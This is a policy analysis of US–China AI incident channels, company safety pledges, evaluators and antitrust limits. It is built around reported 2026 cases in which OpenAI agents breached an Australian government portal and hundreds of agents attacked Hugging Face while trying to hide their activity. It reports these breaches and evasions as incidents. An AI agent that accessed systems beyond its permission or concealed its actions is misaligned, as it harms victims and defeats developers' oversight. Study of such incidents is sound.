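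The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. OpenAI found it by looking back through billions of agent runs, and might have found it somewhat before 12 August. Only better monitoring could have reduced this delay, so to shorten similar ones, a government would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. A law requiring developers to report a breach within three days of discovery would not have helped, and might give a careless developer a reason not to look very hard.

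A domestic reporting law could have shortened the 29 days between discovery and the email. If the law had required OpenAI to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the email. American state laws set deadlines for reporting some incidents, but developers report to state officials, who have no duty to tell a foreign government.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting such incidents, along with six reports, none of which covered the Australian breach. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI uses a slower publication process for incidents that affect a third party. Delaying publication makes sense if the victim still has a flaw to fix, but it does not explain why OpenAI took so long to tell the victim.

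Australia then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it received hoaxes. The prime minister's office first heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. The agency had rated the impact as "low", which partly excuses it for not alerting ministers urgently. A treaty could shorten this delay by requiring each government to name a contact point that is staffed day and night.

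The five-day wait before the public announcement may not have been too long, since the portal was already offline and officials were still checking what the agent had done.

A simple sum helps to compare the remedies. The time until a government's security experts hear of an incident is

$T = d + r + h$,

where $d$ is the time the developer takes to discover it, $r$ is the time it takes to report, and $h$ is the time the receiving government takes to pass the report to the right people. In the Medicare case the Signals Directorate heard after

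$T = 54 + 29 + 5 = 88$ days.

A 72-hour reporting rule and a contact point that passed on the message the same day would have cut the total to 57 days. If OpenAI had instead discovered the breach within two days, with nothing else changed, the total would have been 36 days. All three improvements together would have cut it to five.

OpenAI contacted Australia without going through the US government. This was fairly easy because OpenAI had a team in Australia and the US and Australia are allies. An American company might hesitate to email a Chinese ministry about a flaw in a Chinese government system, and its lawyers would probably want to ask the US government first. A channel between governments matters more in that case, although it adds a step.

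### Why the victim may know before the developer

Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, discovered an attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. According to reporting cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they were doing.

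So for four days the public knew about the attack, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had taken part in it. During that time, a channel that carried only developers' reports would have had no report to pass on. A reporting deadline that ran from the developer's discovery would have started only on 20 July.

Both companies were American, so the attack did not cause a crisis between states. If the victim had been a Chinese company that ran part of a power grid, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American computers for four days. It might reasonably have suspected an American military operation. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, similarly says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

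In this situation Beijing would need to ask a question through the channel. Washington would then have to find out quickly from every large American developer whether the agents were its own. There are few enough frontier developers for this to be practical. But a company that had not yet searched its records could honestly give the wrong answer, as OpenAI might have done on 17 July.

Services Australia needed OpenAI to tell it about the breach, while Hugging Face already knew it was under attack but needed somebody to identify the attacker. A reporting system that relied only on developers or only on victims would therefore have missed one of these two incidents, or learned of it late.

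### What the United States and China have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York shortly before the September summit. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent gave out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples, the news site Arab48 reports.

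On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House published a fact sheet on what he and President Trump had agreed. It announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave China's version, which described a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents, and said the next round of talks would be in November.

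These short texts leave out most of what an official on duty would need to know. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It also names no agency to run the channel. It is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and neither government has stated a role for companies in the channel.

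In October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

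Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Asia–Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Trump said both leaders thought at least minimal safeguards would be positive. When asked what those safeguards would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, iDNES.cz reports.

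The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a larger result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he also described the agreement as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These promises differ, because a missile defence system that fires automatically might break the first but comply with the second. According to VOA, neither version appeared in a written statement after the meeting, so no text settles which one the leaders meant.

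| Subject | In the governments' written accounts | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one | Bessent called it a direct channel for serious incidents |
| What triggers a warning | Nothing | Before the September summit, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups |
| Who staffs it | Nothing | Nothing specific, though Bessent and He led the September talks |
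| Testing before release | Nothing | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing | Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on it |
| Part for companies | Nothing | Nothing specific |

Whether the dialogue has formally met depends on whether the September talks between He and Bessent count as a session. China counts them, although they took place before the leaders announced the dialogue. On 24 November, an opinion article in Caixin described the next session as due that month. UDN gave the date as 27 November, without naming a source. It is unclear whether that session took place, or whether anyone has started operating the channel.

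Kratsios wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." An incident channel can respect that American limit, since each government could warn the other without accepting any rule about how its companies build AI. But Washington would need some domestic rule on reporting, because if American developers may choose which incidents to report, an American promise to warn China covers only those incidents.

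### The nuclear precedent

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 sent radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away had detected radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It entered into force a month later, partly because it needed the consent of only three states.

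The convention applies to accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety. It covers facilities that belong to the state and those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so private power companies are included. The state must do the following:

1. It notifies the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and tells the agency too.
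2. It gives the time, the exact location and the nature of the accident.
3. It promptly adds what it knows about the cause, the size of the release and the weather that will carry it.
4. It answers affected states' requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable.

Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times. In Australia, an email from OpenAI went unread for a day and a half, which such a contact point would have prevented.

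Governments use domestic law to get the information from companies, as they do under other treaties. In the United States, for example, a nuclear plant must tell the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. Triolo's domestic reporting system would serve the same purpose for AI.

A nuclear accident is also easier to report because the reactor stays in one place, its operators can usually tell when something has gone badly wrong, and the wind determines which countries are in danger. An AI agent can reach a computer in any country, and nobody at the company may be watching. Other states can also detect radiation without being told about an accident. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state gave notice under the convention. No comparable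 network of sensors could detect an American agent entering a server in Australia.

The duty to report does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, though states may choose to report them. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI. After an attack by AI agents, China might then be unable to tell whether the United States was silent because a company had not noticed what its agents had done or because the agents belonged to the Pentagon.

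### Designing a warning that works

Experts disagree about how serious an incident must be before one state warns another. Triolo thinks an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would produce many trivial warnings, and officials who received one every day might soon stop reading them carefully. But it could also allow earlier warnings, because a developer can usually tell that its agent entered a foreign system long before anyone knows how much harm it did.

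Governments could use both tests. They would require a routine notice between technical staff for unauthorised access abroad and a call to senior officials for serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that the two countries' leaders should be told quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. A routine notice might have been enough for the Medicare portal incident.

A sensible compromise is to count the deadline for giving notice from when the developer has good reason to suspect a breach. Counting from the break-in would punish a developer for an incident it could not have detected, but if the count began only after the developer finished investigating, it could decide how long to wait. The first notice would need only a few facts: which system was involved, when the breach happened, and whether the agent is still active. The developer could report the cause later.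 The nuclear convention similarly requires a quick notice followed by further information, although it sets no number of hours.

The developer could report to its own government, the victim or both. Reporting to the government lets officials coordinate, but also lets them delay or suppress an embarrassing report. Telling the victim directly is faster. For a breach like the Medicare one, the developer should probably tell both at once, because the agency needed to close its portal whatever the diplomats decided. Hugging Face's experience suggests that victims should be able to start an inquiry too.

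None of these duties on developers would work well for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country runs a published Chinese model on rented chips, the model's developer has no record of what it does. The cloud provider may have some of the evidence, and the victim may have the rest. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so if a channel relied on developers' logs, Beijing would probably learn more about American agents than Washington would learn about Chinese ones.

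A company may also fear that its report will be used as evidence against it. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce whose work includes examining whether OpenAI broke the law. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Another company's lawyers could still decide that it is safer to put as little as possible in a report.

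Aviation offers one way to reduce this fear. Under an American scheme, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly prevent a developer's report from being used as evidence if it was prompt and honest, while still letting the victim sue over the damage. Governments would need reassurance too, so a treaty could say that a state does not admit responsibility by sending a warning.

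Secrecy can protect the victim, because publicly describing a flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. But officials also have political reasons to keep an incident quiet. A rule could set a publication date after the repair, with a short extension if the victim needs one.

A warning between rivals reveals more. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network, China would learn about the network's weakness and the agent's skill. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could keep the first notice short and explain how the agent got in only if the victim needed to know. But leaving out that explanation would give China less evidence that the intrusion was an accident.

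Australia's response shows that the usefulness of a warning depends on what the recipient can do with it. Services Australia took the portal offline more than five and a half days after OpenAI's email arrived. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, and on the 17th it helped schedule a call five days later with the company's security staff in San Francisco. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, so part of this delay was avoidable.

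A treaty could require the warning state to have the developer stop the agent, keep its records and make an engineer available within hours. The state would need legal power to enforce these duties. The state receiving the warning would also have duties, such as protecting the information and asking questions before it retaliated. In the imaginary attack on the Chinese grid, the Chinese government would want the agents' records as well as a diplomat's assurance that nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI would have those records, so the US government could not promise to share them unless the company agreed or the law compelled it to.

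## Can companies' own pledges stand in for a treaty?

OpenAI could promise today to hand over its agents' records after the next serious incident, without waiting for a new law. AI companies have made several safety promises in this way since 2024, and some have given outsiders information that no government could demand. But a company can drop a pledge without breaking international law, and a pledge by American companies does not restrain a competitor in China.

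### Four kinds of pledge

| Pledge | Who made it | Main content | Who checks it | Penalty in the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen developers at first, with more later | Publish a framework for severe risks, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high | Outside groups, from what companies publish | None |
| Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, since 2025 | Developers that choose to report | Answer a common questionnaire about managing risks | Readers of the published answers | None |
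| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee | An evaluator that each company picks | None |
| Embedded evaluators, since September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | The evaluators, within limits agreed with the company | None |

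The companies at the Seoul summit made their promises to the British and South Korean governments and to the public. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they came from several countries, including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, and said they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

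The tracker that ITU cites came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The project rated six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six noncompliant by grading each company's published policy against the parts of the promise. The grades are one reviewer's opinion, based mostly on what each company wrote and partly on whether it had acted on it. A company could therefore do well with a good policy that no outsider had seen it follow. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the project's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not kept every part of the promise.

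An undated copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists eleven companies with a published policy, though xAI's was still a draft. Ten of them were original Seoul signatories, which fits the tracker's six and four. The list covers only publication, so it doesn't show whether the policies had improved.

The Hiroshima scheme began with a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to questions on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and incident management. About twenty organisations answered in the first round. Readers can compare the answers because every company gets the same questions, but the OECD does not inspect the companies. If a developer writes that it tests every model for dangerous cyber skills, a foreign ministry still has to find out how thorough the tests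 were.

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The Accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass quite different audits and both claim to have complied.

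The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing. Their companies run two of the largest cloud services, whose records inspectors would need. The president's signature does not make the Accord an American promise to other governments, because the commitments are the companies' own. The signatories accepted, however, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

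### How much an embedded evaluator can see

Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the only one of the four that puts outsiders inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it first, on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same in a post on X, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Bank supervisors work for a regulator that can demand documents and impose penalties, whereas an AI evaluator has only the rights the company grants it.

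METR was the first to get this access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic wants them to see information that it cannot publish because competitors or criminals could use it, and then to share their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms:

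- Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.
- Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.
- METR can publicly question a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

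Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Each company also chooses its own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient.

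The first big test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions and described the important ones in general terms. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

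The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the evaluator promise excellent but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He blames the burden of protecting intellectual property more than bad faith. That seems fair, since Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering account of the redactions, which is more than most companies allow an outside reviewer to do. But a rival government would want to see the evidence itself, which Anthropic withheld.

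### Why slowing down alone is hard

Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. In this table the first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to Company A and the second is what it is worth to Company B:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (3 each) than both race (1 each). But A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result.

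A conditional pledge can give both companies a reason to keep slowing. If A and B each pledge to slow for as long as the other does, a company that starts racing makes the other race too, and ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. This works only if each can see what the other is doing.

Independent checking helps here. Say an evaluator has a probability $p$ of catching a company that races in secret, early enough for its rival to respond. The cheat expects

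$4(1 - p) + 1 \times p = 4 - 3p$,

which is less than 3 when $p$ is above one third. A fairly mediocre evaluator would be enough. But if the company thinks that winning the race alone is worth 10, cheating yields $10 - 9p$ and the evaluator has to catch it more than 78% of the time. The checks therefore need to improve as the companies come to believe that the prize is bigger.

A government can change the payoffs directly. If it fines a company $F$ for racing and catches it with probability $q$, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does once

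$qF > 1$.

The fine has to be large relative to what the company stands to gain, and California's maximum fine would hardly change a frontier developer's incentives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that companies can also gain by being careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, a reputation for being careful would have the same effect as the fine if it were worth more than 1 point. It may well be worth that much when the pledge is to publish a risk report. That is harder to believe when the pledge is to delay for a year, because the company could lose its lead and many of its customers.

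The table also leaves out the fact that there are more than two developers, and one that refuses to slow down can spoil the bargain for the rest. It doesn't account for a company that thinks it is much more careful than its rivals, which may prefer winning the race to slowing down with them.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly matches the table's prediction, since a company that is well ahead can pause without losing the race.

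Yet both companies slowed some of their work later that year while rivals carried on:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.
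- OpenAI said in late September that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It also shelved the October release of its next model, Reuters reported.

The August and September pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own agents broke into or probed other organisations' systems. A company that carries on after such an incident risks lawsuits, new laws and another break-in, so slowing down may be the better business decision even if its rivals do not. The pauses show that a developer can stop for weeks without a treaty, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year because of a danger nobody has yet seen.

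Anthropic's next delay was a better test because no incident had prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

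Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic did move something in its schedule. If so, investor protection law made the pledge more believable than the essay did. Anthropic also kept selling, and released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

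The 14-day wait is short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) imagines that AI, once it can improve itself, needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei recommended that the law make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, or 360 to 540 days over six generations. He was willing to wait about a fifth as long if his rivals did not have to wait too. The rule also exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

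### What Amodei asks of governments

Amodei does not think pledges are enough. His September essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

| Step | What companies would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Admit outside evaluators permanently | Require every frontier developer to do so |
| Democratic coordination | Agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Support forms of coordination that are "legally challenging" |
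| Global coordination | Nothing specific | Try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and take the difficulty of verification seriously |

An Anthropic co-founder uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and evaluators time to confirm that they are safe, without halting training. His essay links the term to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees. Because passing laws takes time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

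In November he turned the plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He wants federal law to be a minimum that US states can exceed. He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

Rivals have backed the plan only in part. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but proposed no policy of his own. He thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A treaty on training would require more than withholding capabilities.

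Another reason the third step may be the hardest is that Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, which China wanted lifted at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

### When competition law treats restraint as a cartel

Each developer can slow down on its own without breaking competition law. Rivals that agree to produce less or develop more slowly run a legal risk, because their agreement looks like a cartel. The conditional pledge that would help in the payoff table is therefore also the most likely to draw a regulator's scrutiny.

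In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement among rivals to limit output without considering its benefits, and executives can go to prison for it. Courts judge other agreements case by case, but safety is a weak defense for an agreement to compete less. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, and that an association could not overrule it.

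EU law is even more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 1969 American prosecutors brought a similar case against carmakers accused of jointly delaying pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

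A court could find it important that those carmakers held back a technology that would have protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one that might harm it. Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. An agreement to share test methods or set a minimum security standard would have a good chance of passing. An agreement not to train larger models before 2028 would be much less likely to pass.

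Governments can make room for more. The options differ in how much they permit:

- Companies can lobby jointly for a law that slows everyone, since American antitrust law generally protects petitions to government.
- They can ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable letter reduces the risk, but private parties can still sue.
- Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a national defence need. Officials supervise it, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims.
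- Congress can pass an exemption, or simply order each developer to wait. Companies that obey a law of that kind don't need an agreement with one another.

Government supervision matters because developers who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or customers. Having an official attend, publishing the minutes and keeping to a narrow subject would all reduce that risk. The White House Accord has its signatories meet regularly but does not exempt them from antitrust law, so they would be wise to discuss tests but not training schedules.

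An American antitrust exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can act against foreign companies whose agreement affects the European market. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also restricts agreements among rivals to hold back new technology. A pact between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek might therefore need antitrust approval from American, European and Chinese authorities. Those governments would then be doing much of the negotiating that a treaty requires.

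### Pledges before a treaty, and across a border

Pledges can still help negotiators. METR's six staff are finding out what an evaluator needs to see and what a developer insists on hiding, and a government could learn this before it writes an inspection rule. A company's voluntary safety framework can also become legally binding. California now lets its attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But enforcement gives a company's lawyers good reason to promise less, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a framework for the California law that is separate from its own scaling policy.

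A pledge changes the payoff table little when the companies are in different countries. If A is American and B is Chinese, and the US government makes A slow down while nobody restrains B, A gets 0 and B gets 4. The US government can foresee this, so it may not pass the law, and A may use the same argument to abandon its pledge. The Accord has no Chinese signatories. The Seoul pledge did include a Chinese company, but that did not commit the Chinese government to making the company comply.

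A treaty would let each government offer to restrain its own company in return for the other doing the same. Each would still have to check that the other was complying, and the American evaluators are of limited use for that because Beijing gets the same redacted copy of METR's report as everyone else. The two governments would have to agree on who could see the redacted parts, since Anthropic's contract with METR cannot settle that.

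## Which formal roles for companies have been proposed, and how have similar ones worked?

Governments that negotiate over a developer's evidence will have to decide what part the developer plays in writing the rules. Companies could vote, join without voting, sign an agreement of their own, give technical advice, or help with standards that officials supervise. Other industries have tried all of these. Most international organisations already give private groups some kind of access, but very few give them a vote. An estimate that Daugirdas cites put the share giving access at 56% in 1990 and above 90% two decades later.

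### Voting beside governments

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, is the main exception. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual conference, and each delegate votes individually. The government picks the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's leading employers' and workers' organisations.

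A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes, so even when they all vote in favour, they need a third of the other delegates. Employers have a quarter of the votes and cannot block a convention alone, but they can with slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it and applies to employers through national law.

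This arrangement has lasted for more than a century and produced about 190 conventions. It has also given employers a formal way to resist decisions they disagree with. In 1996 most employers' delegates abstained on a convention to protect people who work at home. The convention passed, but few states have ratified it. In 2012 the employers' group disputed that the ILO's convention on freedom of association protects a right to strike, and the committee that reviews states' compliance could not agree on which cases to examine that year. The dispute continued into 2023, when the ILO's governing body asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

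The best-known proposal to give AI companies a similar standing is Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). Bremmer is the political scientist who described a "technopolar" world, and Suleyman was then running an AI developer, Inflection AI. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, so companies should attend international summits and be "signatories to any agreements on AI". They repeated the idea a few months later in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, and admitted that it may be close to unprecedented.

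Employers vote at the ILO, but the proposal doesn't mention votes for companies, and states would keep a final veto. Companies would sign the agreement themselves, however, which employers don't do at the ILO. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would also take part.

Bremmer and Suleyman would create at least three bodies or arrangements:

- A scientific body would assess AI's risks for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
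- The United States and China would try to slow the spread of dangerous systems, perhaps by monitoring chips and data centres.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial regulators deal with banks whose collapse would endanger others.

The board could also take down an extremely dangerous open-weight model or direct national authorities to do so, although copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

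It is unclear what a company's signature would add to an agreement. If an agreement takes effect only after OpenAI signs, OpenAI has a veto, even if the text gives states the final decision. If the agreement takes effect without OpenAI, the company's signature adds little more than a pledge would, unless a national law or a contract backs it up.

Choosing who speaks for the industry is also difficult. An ILO employer delegate represents thousands of firms that share an interest in labour costs, whereas the few frontier AI developers compete with each other and disagree about basic questions such as whether models should be open. Rivalry between states makes the choice harder. After the Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954, Western employers complained that the Soviet employer delegates were really state managers, though the conference seated them. American companies could make the same complaint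 about a delegate from a Chinese developer with a state shareholder.

Bremmer and Suleyman answer critics of company involvement by pointing out that governments used to leave technology companies alone until the companies overstepped, then reacted harshly, which hurt both the companies and the public. They suggest that involving developers from the start might avoid this. This is a good reason to talk to developers early, but governments can do so without asking them to sign anything.

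### Joining without a vote on treaties

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has 194 member states, and around a thousand companies, universities and other organisations belong to its sectors for radio, technical standards and development. A company's engineers can propose a standard and help draft it in a study group, but only states vote on the ITU's treaties, such as the one that allocates radio frequencies.

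Most ITU technical standards go through a fast procedure in which states and companies comment on a draft. The draft can pass in about two months if nobody raises a serious objection. Standards that affect regulation go through a slower procedure that governments control. Both kinds of standard are voluntary unless a government or a customer requires them.

Chinese companies have used this system well. Daugirdas writes that China passed laws in 2018 to encourage its companies to join international standards bodies. By 2021, China held more than 30% of the leadership positions in the ITU's technical committees. The engineers in those positions gave their companies influence, but probably also gave some to the Chinese government. The government showed its power over the industry that same year, when its crackdown on digital platforms cut the value of Chinese technology companies by a trillion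 dollars. The ITU's example therefore suggests that companies can bring rival states into the same technical work, and that a company's seat may in practice be another seat for its government.

Bayer's proposed treaty organisation for AI would divide the work in a similar way. Its members would include states, the main AI companies, research institutes and civil society groups. Governments would have a veto over the basic ethical standards, and independent working groups would write the technical standards for applying them. To attract states with very different political systems, Bayer would at first limit the organisation to preventing catastrophes and leave human rights out of its founding agreement.

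She thinks engineers from competing companies can often agree when their governments cannot, and points to the IEEE, a professional association that writes technical standards. She also argues that companies already lobby governments privately, so giving them a formal role would make some of that lobbying public.

In the notification treaty, states could agree on the 30 days and the threshold of 10²⁷ operations, then leave a working group to decide how to count operations. But the counting rule may determine who has to give notice. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁶ to have an older model write some of the training data. The developer must give notice if both count, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, but not if only the training counts. A committee of company engineers could settle the counting rule in a technical document that few ministers would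 read.

The ITU's slower procedure would partly address this problem, because governments could require it for any counting rule that changes who is covered. They would need their own engineers to recognise such rules. Membership also gives the organisation no right to a company's evidence, so a developer's engineer could contribute a great deal to the counting rules without disclosing anything about the developer's next training run.

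### A treaty for states and a second agreement for companies

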